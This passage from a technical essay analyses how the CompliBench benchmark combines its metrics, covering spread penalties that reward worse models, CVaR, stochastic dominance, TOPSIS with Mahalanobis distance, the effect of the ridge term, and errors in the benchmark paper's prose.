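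The fifth premise is the weakest. CompliBench publishes the Task 2 scores alongside OCS, so a customer could see that those scores had collapsed. There is also no evidence that any developer has tried this. The incentive would be stronger if a purchase or a release depended on the composite. Zhang and colleagues recommend using OCS to decide on releases, and say that a large gap between the tasks should block a model. A team that followed this advice could hold back a new version because it had become better at Task 2.

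This can happen even if no one intends to underperform. A team that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest OCS may unknowingly discard a more capable one.

In *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026) formalize the idea that developers respond to what a benchmark rewards. They model benchmarking as a principal-agent game, a standard economic tool for studying how one party's rewards shape another's effort. They object that benchmarks usually give every test item the same weight, although some items matter more to society. A non-monotonic score goes further and in effect gives some items a negative weight.

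### Levelling down

Philosophers have a similar objection to the view that inequality is bad in itself. On this view, if the better-off lost their advantages and nobody else gained, the result would be better in one respect, because the inequality would be gone. In his lecture *Equality or Priority?* (1991), Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection and gave the example of blinding the sighted without helping the blind.

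Many egalitarians reply that equality is one value among several. They can accept that levelling down is better in one respect and still hold that it is worse overall. This reply can't defend a composite score, because the score is the overall assessment. When OCS rises after performance on Task 2 drops, the formula ranks the worse model higher overall.

The comparison is also limited because Parfit was writing about people, who can have a complaint about being worse off than others. A gap between a model's file-level and line-level accuracy gives no one such a complaint, so the case for valuing equality in itself is weaker for most benchmarks than for societies. The exception is when the conditions stand for groups of people, such as speakers of different dialects.

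Researchers in finance, where spread is used to measure risk, have found the same fault in rules that trade off the mean against the variance. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) compares two investments with three equally likely outcomes.

| Investment | Outcomes | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean / standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
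| A | −0.3, 0.6, 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.616 | 0.811 |
| B | −0.3, 0.6, 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.122 | 0.802 |

B never pays less than A and sometimes pays twice as much, but A has the higher Sharpe ratio (mean divided by standard deviation). If an investor who chose B gave away part of the best payoff, reducing it from 2.4 to 1.5, B's ratio would rise to 0.816, higher than A's.

The repaired measure lets the investor set aside whatever part of the outcome gives the remainder the best balance of mean and variance, and it scores only the remainder. On a benchmark, each model would get the highest score it could reach by underperforming, so it would gain nothing by actually underperforming.

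With this repair, some improvements no longer raise the score. As *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) points out, the repaired measure is monotonic but not strictly so. In the SGS example, the score would rise to 0.216 and stay there however far the third result rose above 0.32. For the top three models on CompliBench, the repaired OCS would equal the Task 1 CRGS, and increases in their published Task 2 scores would not change it.

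### Is evenness worth something in itself?

A defender of spread penalties can argue that evenness is useful, even if it isn't good in itself. When a model's results are predictable, users can plan how much checking to do and how many staff to assign to it, whereas an uneven model keeps surprising them.

This defence works well when two models have the same average. It gives a reason to prefer the more even one, and a monotonic score can also rank that model higher. The defence is much less convincing when one model is at least as good as the other everywhere.

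In the SGS example, the conditions are files, modules and lines, and an auditor knows which one a question concerns. A model with accuracies of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2 is easier to plan around than one with 0.2 on all three, because the auditor can trust the first model's answers about files and check the rest, but must check all of the second model's answers. The hypothetical agent that always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 is predictable in the same way.

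The defence fails for OCS as well. If a model gets better at labelling snippets and no worse at Task 1, an auditor who needs both tasks done is more likely to get both right. An auditor who preferred the old, lower standard of labelling could trust the labels less.

LegalEval-Q is a harder case because users may not know in advance which questions the model will answer well. Suppose a lawyer tries the model on the one question it answers perfectly, then relies on its other answers, which are all poor. The improvement on that one question has misled the lawyer, and a model that answered every question poorly would have done less harm. The score should fall here because the lawyer's trust is misplaced. But how much harm this does depends on how people form their trust and whether they check the answers, and the standard deviation measures neither.

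A score can be monotonic and still favor balance. In *Fairness-Aware Performance Evaluation for Multi-Party Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Xu and Luo (2026) require both properties of a score for solutions that have to satisfy several parties, and prove that a score based on the product of the parties' results can have both. The geometric mean is a root of such a product, so it has the same two properties.

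### Removing the penalty or counting only shortfalls

The simplest repair is to remove the penalty and keep the power mean. Without its penalty, SGS is a harmonic mean, which is already lower for an uneven model than for a consistent one with the same average. Parfit proposed the Priority View as an alternative to equality. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but benefits to the better-off still count. Similarly, a power mean with an exponent below 1 rises more when a model improves on a weak result than when it improves equally on a strong one, but it rises in both cases.

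Another repair penalizes only results below the mean. The penalty is the average shortfall, counting results above the mean as zero, which statisticians call the absolute semideviation. For the uneven model, only the result of 0.2 is below the mean, by 0.4, so the average shortfall is 0.4 / 3 = 0.133 and the penalized score is 0.467. Capping every result at the model's mean before averaging gives the same score.

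This score is monotonic as long as the weight on the shortfall is no more than 1. Raising a strong result also raises the mean, which makes the weak results fall further short, but the extra shortfall can't exceed the rise in the mean. With a weight of 2, raising one of three results of 0.2 to 1.0 lowers the score from 0.200 to 0.111. Measuring shortfalls from a fixed target, such as 0.5, avoids the problem at any weight, because improving one result then doesn't change the others' shortfalls.

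A rank-weighted average works similarly. With three results, the worst can have a weight of 5/9, the middle one 3/9 and the best 1/9. The score is then the mean minus half the average gap between two results drawn at random with replacement. Every weight is positive, so improving any result raises the score. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) describes a wider family of measures that combine a mean with a deviation and stay monotonic.

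The table compares these repairs with the mean minus the standard deviation.

| Score | Uneven model (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) | Its best result rises to 1.0 | Three results of 0.2 | One of them rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.306 | 0.303 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.398 | 0.404 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| Mean minus average shortfall | 0.467 | 0.489 | 0.200 | 0.289 |
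| Rank-weighted average | 0.444 | 0.456 | 0.200 | 0.289 |
| Average of the worst two | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

### The average of the worst cases

The last row of the table is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages a chosen share of all outcomes, starting from the worst. If the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as the share shrinks it approaches the minimum. CVaR can't fall when a result improves, but it doesn't rise if that result is outside the worst share.

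*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports the mean of the worst 20% of runs for AI agents that collect trade records from a simulated online service. The service sometimes fails or returns duplicate records, and a random seed determines the details of each run. Agents are scored by comparing the records they submit with the correct ones. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by mean score but scored 0.00 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. A user who saw only the average would not have known that GPT-4o could fail completely.

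When conditions are about equally hard, chance biases CVaR downwards, though less than it biases the minimum. In the earlier example of ten conditions with a true accuracy of 0.5, the mean of the two lowest scores averages 0.43, compared with 0.41 for the lowest score.

When scores measure harm, the highest scores are the worst cases. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability, and a formula combined their ratings into one risk score per prompt. The main measure is each model's average risk over its worst 5% of prompts, about 45 prompts.

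Abhishek and colleagues argue that averages hide much of the danger, but their table gives only limited support for this. Ranking the models by worst-case risk gives the same order as ranking them by mean risk, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Claude has a slightly lower mean risk (0.449 to 0.463) but a higher worst-case risk (3.78 to 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues also caution that their data can't separate some neighbouring models.

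They recommend using CVaR as a limit to rule models out rather than to rank them all. A limit of 4, for instance, would leave five of the 11 models. This suits a user who cares about severe failures and has other ways to choose among the models that pass. The measure can still reward underperformance, because a model can get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

### Stochastic dominance

All of these repairs require someone to choose an exponent, a weight or a share of worst cases. A stochastic dominance test avoids that choice by checking whether one model would win under every reasonable option.

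When two models have the same number of results, we can sort each model's results from worst to best and compare them pair by pair. If one model is at least as good in every pair, it has first-order dominance over the other, and any user who prefers higher results should prefer it. Second-order dominance compares the worst results, then the sums of the two worst, and so on. A model whose total is at least as high at every step has a CVaR at least as high for every share of worst cases, and any user who prefers higher results and dislikes risk should prefer it.

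The even model has running totals of 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, and the uneven model has 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8, so the even model has second-order dominance. It doesn't have first-order dominance, because the uneven model's middle and best results are higher than 0.6. Results of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0 dominate three results of 0.2 in both senses, but SGS ranks the three results of 0.2 higher.

The Task 1 results of three CompliBench models show both a clear case and an undecided one.

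| Running total of RCS, Task 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst law | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.274 |
| Two worst laws | 0.637 | 0.531 | 0.574 |
| All three laws | 1.037 | 0.948 | 0.882 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dominates the other two. Neither Claude 3.7 Sonnet nor GPT-4o dominates the other, because GPT-4o is ahead on the worst laws but behind in total. A cautious user could reasonably choose GPT-4o, and a less cautious one Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A composite score would have ranked one above the other without showing that the order depends on the user's attitude to risk.

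*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applied second-order dominance to language models. Researchers had already used dominance to compare other machine-learning systems, as in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022). Nitsure and colleagues point out that the mean minus the standard deviation can contradict second-order dominance. The absolute semideviation, CVaR and a rank-based measure related to the Gini index do not have this problem.

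Nitsure and colleagues settle undecided cases by allowing small violations. They define the violation as the share of the squared gap between two models' curves of running totals that goes against the proposed winner, and accept the winner if it is below a threshold, such as 8%, 25% or 40%. In Task 1 of CompliBench, o1 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro on the worst law and the two worst laws but is slightly behind on the total, 0.227 to 0.231. The violation is less than 0.1%, so o1 wins at any of these thresholds. For GPT-4o against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the violation is 44% one way and 56% the other, so the pair remains undecided. Nitsure and colleagues also rank models without a threshold, by averaging each model's violations against all the others, but then a model's rank can depend on which others are in the comparison.

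They tested the method on 12 models' answers to 5,000 instructions, scoring each answer with eight automatic metrics. They converted the metrics to percentiles, combined them into one value per answer with a geometric mean, and compared the models' distributions of these values. Flan-T5, an older model, ranked near the bottom under the dominance tests but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure. Win rate counts how often a model beats the others but does not measure how badly it loses.

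The dominance ranking agreed fairly well with ChatGPT's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75. ChatGPT stood in for human judges, so this is only indirect evidence that people would agree with the ranking.

Combining the metrics first can hide how they vary together. Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, therefore developed a first-order test that compares several metrics at once. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applied dominance to training. Earlier safety training typically limited a model's average score on a measure of how unsafe its answers are, which allows rare but severe failures. The new method instead requires the whole distribution of scores to compare favourably with a reference model's.

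## TOPSIS and Mahalanobis distance for combining correlated metrics

CompliBench's RCS combines six metrics for one task under one law. It is a variant of TOPSIS, the Technique for Order Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, which Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981. RCS replaces the ordinary distance in TOPSIS with Mahalanobis distance.

TOPSIS is common in engineering and logistics, and AI researchers use it too. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) uses it to score three methods of explaining a model's predictions. The criteria are complexity, faithfulness and stability, and the scores serve as weights for merging the three explanations into one.

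### TOPSIS step by step

Suppose a firm compares three models on accuracy and speed, weighting accuracy at 0.8 and speed at 0.2. The steps below follow Hwang and Yoon's method as *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) restates it.

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each metric.
2. Normalise each column by dividing its values by the square root of the sum of their squares. This puts accuracy and speed on comparable scales. The divisor here is 1.25 for accuracy and 70 for speed.
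3. Multiply each column by its weight.
4. Build the ideal option from the best value in each column and the worst option from the poorest. Here the ideal is (0.512, 0.171) and the worst is (0.384, 0.057).
5. Measure the straight-line distance from each model to both points, by squaring the gap on each metric, adding the squares and taking the square root.
6. Divide the distance to the worst option by the sum of the two distances.

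The result is the closeness ratio, which is 1 for the ideal option and 0 for the worst.

| Model | Accuracy | Answers per minute | Weighted accuracy | Weighted speed | Distance to ideal | Distance to worst | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 20 | 0.512 | 0.057 | 0.114 | 0.128 | 0.528 |
| B | 0.75 | 30 | 0.480 | 0.086 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.523 |
| C | 0.60 | 60 | 0.384 | 0.171 | 0.128 | 0.114 | 0.472 |

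Model A narrowly ranks first. With equal weights, model C would rank first with a score of 0.78, against 0.30 for B and 0.22 for A, because the models differ much more in speed than in accuracy.

Anyone who copies the ratio from a paper should check which distance is in the numerator. *A new synthesis procedure for TOPSIS based on AHP* (Aguarón-Joven, Escobar-Urmeneta and colleagues, 2015) uses the distance to the ideal, so low values are better. Costa and colleagues give the same formula but say to rank high values first, which would put the worst option at the top.

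In the original method, the ideal and worst points come from the options under comparison, so adding or removing an option can change the order of the others. RCS fixes the two points in advance, at scores of 1 and 0 on every metric.

### How TOPSIS treats uneven metrics

With these fixed points and equal weights, the ordinary closeness ratio depends only on the mean M and standard deviation S of a model's metrics. Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, give the two distances, after dividing by the square root of the number of metrics, as

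- distance to the worst = √(M² + S²)
- distance to the ideal = √((1 − M)² + S²).

A model with the same result on every metric has S = 0, so its closeness ratio equals that result. Spread adds S² to both squared distances, which makes the distances more alike and moves the ratio towards 0.5. *Elliptic Generalizations of TOPSIS* (Susmaga and Szczęch, 2023) points out that spread therefore lowers the ratio when the model's mean is above 0.5 and raises it when the mean is below 0.5. Changing two metrics from (0.8, 0.8) to (1.0, 0.6) lowers the ratio from 0.80 to 0.74, while changing (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.0) raises it from 0.20 to 0.26.

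*Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) suggests reporting a range instead of one TOPSIS score, with a different distance measure for each end. The upper end adds up the gaps without squaring them, which lets strengths fully offset weaknesses. The lower end uses only the largest gap from the ideal and the smallest gap from the worst. If the ideal is all ones and the worst all zeros, the upper end is the arithmetic mean and the lower end is the minimum.

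For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six SGS values under Brazilian law, the range would be 0.131 to 0.356, with the upper end allowing full compensation. The ordinary TOPSIS score is 0.366, which is above that range because spread among the values raises the score when their mean is below 0.5, as it is here.

### Double counting

If two metrics measure nearly the same thing, an average counts that thing twice. *Application of independent component analysis and TOPSIS to deal with dependent criteria* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Romano, 2019) gives the example of ranking students by their grades in human resources, physics and linear algebra. Physics and linear algebra both draw on mathematical ability, so the ranking may favour students who are good at mathematics.

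Suppose one model scores 0.9 on ranking and 0.5 on labelling, while another scores 0.5 on ranking and 0.9 on labelling. Ordinary TOPSIS gives both 0.669. If the tester adds a second ranking metric with identical results, the first model rises to 0.725 and the second falls to 0.616, only because TOPSIS now counts ranking performance twice.

This problem is severe in CompliBench's Task 1 because all six metrics describe the same ranked lists. In the six models' scores under Brazilian law, every pair of metrics has a correlation above 0.92, and the correlation between MRR and MAP is 0.997. A single pattern, in which all six metrics rise together, accounts for 99.5% of the total variance.

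### Mahalanobis distance

The statistician P. C. Mahalanobis described the distance named after him in 1936. For two metrics, take the gap between two points on each metric and divide it by that metric's standard deviation. If x and y are the resulting gaps and r is the correlation between the metrics, then

distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).

When r is zero, this is the ordinary distance between the rescaled points. When r is high, gaps in the same direction on both metrics count for less than gaps in opposite directions. With r = 0.9, two points that differ by 1 in the same direction on both metrics are 1.03 apart. If they differ by 1 in opposite directions, they are 4.47 apart. The ordinary distance is 1.41 in both cases.

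Pelegrina and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, the Mahalanobis distance equals the ordinary distance after a transformation that removes the correlations between metrics. Removing them can correct double counting. If the two ranking metrics in the example have a correlation of 0.99, the labelling metric is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1, the two models score 0.669 and 0.668, so they are practically tied again, as they were before the tester added the extra metric.

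Researchers proposed this change to TOPSIS well before CompliBench. *Multiple criteria construction management decisions considering relations between criteria* applied it to construction decisions, and Vega, Aguarón and colleagues (2014) studied it more generally in *Notes on Dependent Attributes in TOPSIS*. Summarising the 2014 paper, Aguarón-Joven and colleagues report that the two distances can produce significantly different rankings even when the metrics are only slightly correlated. They consider this a serious problem for anyone choosing between the two.

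Correlation may not explain all of that difference. Mahalanobis distance also divides each gap by the metric's standard deviation, so it can change a ranking even when the correlations are zero.

Removing correlations doesn't always recover the right ranking either. Pelegrina and colleagues simulated options with two independent hidden qualities, mixed these to produce two correlated metrics, and treated the TOPSIS ranking on the hidden qualities as correct. In a test with 100 options, the Mahalanobis version came closer to that ranking than ordinary TOPSIS did. A method that first estimated the hidden qualities came closer still when there was little noise, but it needed more than about 30 options to work well, and CompliBench has six.

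A more basic difficulty is that correlated metrics are not always redundant. Models that are good at mathematics are often good at programming too, but a user may need both skills. Correcting for covariance would treat them much like two versions of the same metric. The case for a correction is stronger for CompliBench's Task 1 because its metrics come from the same lists.

### Recalculating RCS

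RCS represents a model by a list z of six numbers between 0 and 1, which are the SGS values for Task 1 or the base metrics for Task 2. CompliBench subtracts normalised coverage error and Hamming loss from 1, so higher values are always better.

The next ingredient is a table C, called a covariance matrix, with six rows and six columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each metric across the six models. The other entries are covariances, which show how strongly each pair of metrics moves together. Zhang and colleagues add 0.1 to each diagonal entry, an adjustment called a ridge. The distance between two points a and b is then

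d(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − b)),

where C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. This extends the two-metric formula to any number of metrics. The score is

RCS = d(z, 0) / (d(z, 1) + d(z, 0)),

where 0 and 1 stand for the points with all zeros and all ones.

The inputs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Brazilian law are as follows.

| Metric | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's SGS | Variance across the six models |
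|---|---|---|
| Acc@1 | 0.1314 | 0.003 |
| Acc@5 | 0.4185 | 0.031 |
| R-precision | 0.2965 | 0.017 |
| MRR | 0.5520 | 0.051 |
| MAP | 0.3181 | 0.018 |
| nDCG@5 | 0.4175 | 0.031 |

With ordinary distance, Claude is 0.928 from the worst point and 1.610 from the ideal, so its score is 0.928 / 2.538 = 0.366. With the covariance and the ridge, the distances are 1.855 and 3.819, and the score is 0.327, which matches the published 0.3270.

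The same calculation reproduces the other five models' RCS values for this task and law. Accounting for covariance lowers the six scores by 5% to 11% compared with ordinary distance and leaves their order unchanged. Readers can't repeat the check for Task 2, because the paper shows that task's base metrics only in charts.

The published figure fits a covariance calculated by dividing by five, one less than the number of models. Dividing by six would give 0.332. But CompliBench divides by the full number of laws when it calculates the penalties for spread between laws, so anyone rebuilding the scores needs to use a different convention for each step.

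### Why six models are not enough

A covariance matrix for six metrics contains 21 distinct numbers (six variances and 15 covariances), and the six models supply only 36 results to estimate them from. A stricter limit is that each metric's deviations from its mean add up to zero, so any five models' deviations determine the sixth. Six models can therefore differ in at most five independent ways, and at least one combination of the six metrics has the same value for all of them.

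That combination has zero variance. Mahalanobis distance divides by variance, so without a ridge it would divide by zero, and C would have no inverse. Adding 0.1 to the diagonal gives every combination of metrics a variance of at least 0.1.

A very small ridge would make the inverse possible but not useful. As the ridge shrinks towards zero, the combination of metrics that has the same value for every model dominates both distances, so all six models would approach the same RCS regardless of their results.

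The ridge of 0.1 is about twice the largest metric variance under Brazilian law (0.051) and 37 times the smallest (0.003). A much larger ridge would make the covariances irrelevant and bring the score close to the ordinary TOPSIS result.

### The weights inside RCS

CompliBench doesn't assign weights to the metrics, but the covariance does so implicitly. Some algebra shows that RCS has the same form as ordinary TOPSIS,

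√(M² + S²) / (√(M² + S²) + √((1 − M)² + S²)),

except that M is now a weighted average of the metrics and S is a measure of spread that uses the covariance. Each metric's weight is the sum of its row in C⁻¹, divided by the sum of all the entries in C⁻¹. Metrics with a low variance tend to get more weight.

The table shows how the ridge changes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's RCS under Brazilian law, and the weights of two of its metrics.

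| Ridge | RCS | Weight of Acc@1 | Weight of MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.205 | about 70% | about −25% |
| 0.1 (CompliBench) | 0.327 | 29% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.361 | 18% | 16% |
| Ordinary distance | 0.366 | 17% | 17% |

A tenfold change in the ridge can change the score more than the choice between ordinary and Mahalanobis distance. With a ridge of 0.01, MRR would have a negative weight, so a better MRR would lower the weighted average. Zhang and colleagues use a default ridge of 0.1 but do not explain the choice.

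Acc@1 gets about four times as much weight as MRR because the models differ less on it. This is hard to justify from an auditor's point of view. All six models do badly at putting a correct article first, which gives Acc@1 a small variance but doesn't make it more important. Testing a different set of models would also change the weights.

A tester who wants to choose the weights can't apply them before calculating the covariance, because they would cancel out. According to Aguarón-Joven and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance is the same however the tester normalises the columns. Weighting a column before calculating the covariance only rescales it, so it has no effect either. For example, doubling every value of a metric doubles its gaps but also its standard deviation.

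The weights don't cancel in the procedure of Pelegrina and colleagues, because it computes the covariance from the unweighted columns and then multiplies the gaps by the weights. The model and law rankings could therefore depend on the weights under one procedure but not under another, even if reports describe both as weighted TOPSIS with Mahalanobis distance.

A fixed ridge also prevents complete cancellation, because it doesn't change when a column is rescaled. Entering CompliBench's results as percentages would multiply the variances by 10,000, and a ridge of 0.1 would then have far less effect than it does now.

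### An ideal that no model can reach

RCS measures the distance to a score of 1 on every metric, but even a perfect ranking can't reach 1 on Acc@1 when several articles apply. The maximum is 0.5 with two correct articles and 0.33 with three.

Multiple articles are common in the data. For Brazil, the published label counts total 403 across 208 lines of code, or about 1.9 labels per line if there are no duplicates. A whole file can have more.

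If exactly two articles applied at every location, a model that ranked them perfectly would have an SGS of 0.5 for Acc@1 and 1 for the other five metrics. With ordinary distance, it would score 0.82. With the Brazilian covariance and CompliBench's ridge, its RCS would be only 0.75, because Acc@1 has the largest weight. A reader would then need to compare Claude's 0.327 with a maximum of 0.75.

Acc@1 also has a large effect on the published scores. Without it, Claude's RCS for this task and law would be about 0.385. A simple fix would be to divide each Acc@1 result by its highest possible value, so that a perfect ranking gets full marks and Acc@1 measures whether the first article is correct.

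### When a better metric lowers the score

The previous section showed that penalties for spread can lower the score of a model that improves. The covariance matrix in Mahalanobis distance can have the same effect without an explicit penalty.

With two metrics that have variances of 1, a correlation of 0.9 and no ridge, a model with (0.8, 0.8) scores 0.80. If its second metric rises to 1.0, its score drops to 0.69, although the model is now better on one metric and no worse on the other.

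The reason is easier to see in another form of the two-metric distance:

distance² = (x + y)² / (2(1 + r)) + (x − y)² / (2(1 − r)).

The first term measures the gap that the two metrics share, and the second measures the difference between their gaps. With r = 0.9, the divisors are 3.8 and 0.2, so a difference counts 19 times as much as a shared gap of the same size. At (0.8, 0.8), the model falls short of the ideal equally on both metrics, so the second term is zero. At (0.8, 1.0), it falls short on only one metric, but the second term makes its squared distance to the ideal five times as large as at (0.8, 0.8).

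Mahalanobis distance in effect measures how unusual a gap is, given how the metrics normally vary, so it is useful for finding outliers. But an unusual gap from the ideal isn't necessarily a bad one, and a user doesn't benefit when a model's two metrics fall short by the same amount.

### Does a low RCS show contradictory metrics?

The RCS formula doesn't support either of Zhang and colleagues' interpretations of the score. They write that lower values indicate "contradictory signals across metrics", such as high precision with very low recall, and they take a high value as evidence that a model's metrics are consistent.

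A model that scores 0.1 on all six metrics has an RCS of 0.1, even though its metrics agree perfectly. Disagreement between metrics moves the score towards 0.5, as in ordinary TOPSIS, but the effect is much stronger when the metrics are highly correlated. In the two-metric example, changing (0.8, 0.8) to (1.0, 0.6) keeps the mean the same but lowers the score from 0.80 to 0.57. Changing (0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.0) also keeps the mean the same but raises the score from 0.20 to 0.43, so this model more than doubles its score by becoming less consistent.

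All 36 published scores are below 0.5, the range where disagreement between a model's metrics raises its RCS above its weighted average, M. (RCS is below 0.5 whenever M is.) For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Task 1 results under Brazilian law, M is 0.302 and disagreement raises the score to 0.327.

A reader looking for contradictory metrics would do better to examine the metrics themselves. For the same task and law, Gemini 2.5 Pro's RCS is low (0.0342) because all six of its SGS values are low, from 0.0104 to 0.0547.

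### What the ridge repairs and what it costs

The ridge weakens both effects because it adds the same amount to the variance of every combination of metrics. In the two-metric example, the variance is 1.9 in the shared direction and 0.1 for the difference. A ridge of 0.1 raises these to 2.0 and 0.2, so a difference counts 10 times as much as a shared gap instead of 19 times.

The effect is much greater when the metrics' variances are small. With variances of 0.03, which are typical of CompliBench, the same ridge reduces the ratio to about 1.5.

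| Metrics | No ridge, variances of 1 | Ridge 0.1, variances of 1 | Ridge 0.1, variances of 0.03 | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (0.8, 1.0) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| (1.0, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (0.4, 0.0) | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

In the fourth column, improving the second metric from 0.8 to 1.0 raises the score, as it should. Likewise, if the covariance stays fixed, a small gain in any of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's six SGS values for Task 1 under Brazilian law raises its RCS. The pull towards 0.5 is also weaker, but it remains even with ordinary distance.

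However, the ridge also weakens the correction for double counting, which was the reason for using Mahalanobis distance. In the earlier example with two nearly identical ranking metrics and one labelling metric, ordinary distance gave the two models scores of 0.725 and 0.616, and the full correction made their scores equal. With variances of 0.03 and a ridge of 0.1, they score 0.708 and 0.631, so about 70% of the gap caused by double counting remains.

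A tester can correct double counting more simply by choosing the weights directly. Weights of 0.25 for each ranking metric and 0.5 for the labelling metric give both models a weighted mean of 0.7. The tester has to judge which metrics overlap, but doesn't need a covariance matrix or a ridge term. With positive weights, a better result on any metric always raises the score.

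## Whether rankings survive other choices of formula, weights and models

CompliBench's overall ranking depends on many choices, including the ridge, the penalty weights and the types of average. The ranking is more credible if other reasonable choices produce the same order. Zhang and colleagues promise to test how changing the penalty weights affects the results (an ablation), but their results section contains no such test. Readers can run much of it themselves from the published RCS values.

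### CompliBench's order under other choices

Removing both penalties from OCS leaves all six models in the same order. Giving the gap between tasks any other weight doesn't change the order either, because the models with the higher harmonic means also have the smaller average gaps.

The penalty for spread between laws would have to be far stronger to change the ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks second and GPT-4o third, although GPT-4o's scores vary much less between laws. Their coupled scores, which combine the two tasks within each law, are as follows.

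| Model | Brazil | Singapore | Canada | Geometric mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.245 | 0.254 | 0.413 | 0.2954 | 0.00593 |
| GPT-4o | 0.272 | 0.264 | 0.285 | 0.2736 | 0.00007 |

The two models would tie at the weight δ for which

e^(−δ × (0.00593 − 0.00007)) = 0.2736 / 0.2954,

which is about 13. The default is 2.

The rankings depend more on the choice of laws, tasks and averages. The table shows each model's rank when one of these changes and the published RCS values stay fixed. A model's mean win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins, averaged over the six combinations of task and law.

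| Method | Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.7 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | o1 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCS as published | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| OCS without penalties | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean of the six RCS values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Lowest of the six RCS values | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Mean win rate | 1 | 2= | 2= | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| OCS without Brazil | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
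| OCS without Singapore | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| OCS without Canada | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| CRGS for Task 2 only | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first in every row, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o always take the next two places, and the other three models take the last three. The order within each of these two groups is fragile, since leaving out any one of the three laws swaps two adjacent models, with a different pair each time.

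A user could also keep all three laws but give them unequal weights. With a weighted geometric mean of the coupled scores, and without the small penalty for spread between laws, Claude 3.7 Sonnet beats GPT-4o whenever Canada's law has more than 22% of the weight and loses whenever it has less than 9%. Between those values, the result depends on how the rest is split between Brazil and Singapore. If every division of the weight is equally likely, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ahead of GPT-4o in 71% of cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is first overall in 95%.

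### Errors in CompliBench's text

The paper's prose is a less reliable guide to the ranking than its tables. The summary of findings puts GPT-4o first with an OCS of 0.541, about twice its score in the results table. No non-negative penalty weights could produce 0.541 from the published results, because a harmonic or geometric mean can't exceed its largest input, and GPT-4o's largest RCS is 0.4336. The figure may come from an earlier set of results.

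Several other statements conflict with the tables:

- Zhang and colleagues write that GPT-4o has the highest Task 2 CRGS, at 0.3963. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 0.4011.
- They credit Qwen2.5-72B with the best Task 2 result under Singaporean law, at 0.3666. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 0.3811 and Gemini 2.5 Pro has 0.3715.
- They describe Singaporean law as consistently the hardest in Task 1. Three of the six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have their lowest Task 1 RCS under Brazilian law.

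The first mistake matters most, because a reader who relied on the summary would choose the wrong model.

### Comparisons of aggregation methods

Three recent studies apply several ranking methods to the same results. *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) compares seven ranking methods across 20 models, five datasets and four metrics. The models fill gaps in knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. In the main task, a model sees an incomplete fact, such as "Paris is the capital of …", and ranks the possible answers. The table shows the ranks of four leading models.

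| Method | DualE | HakE | RotatE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPSIS | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Average of z-scores | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Borda count | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
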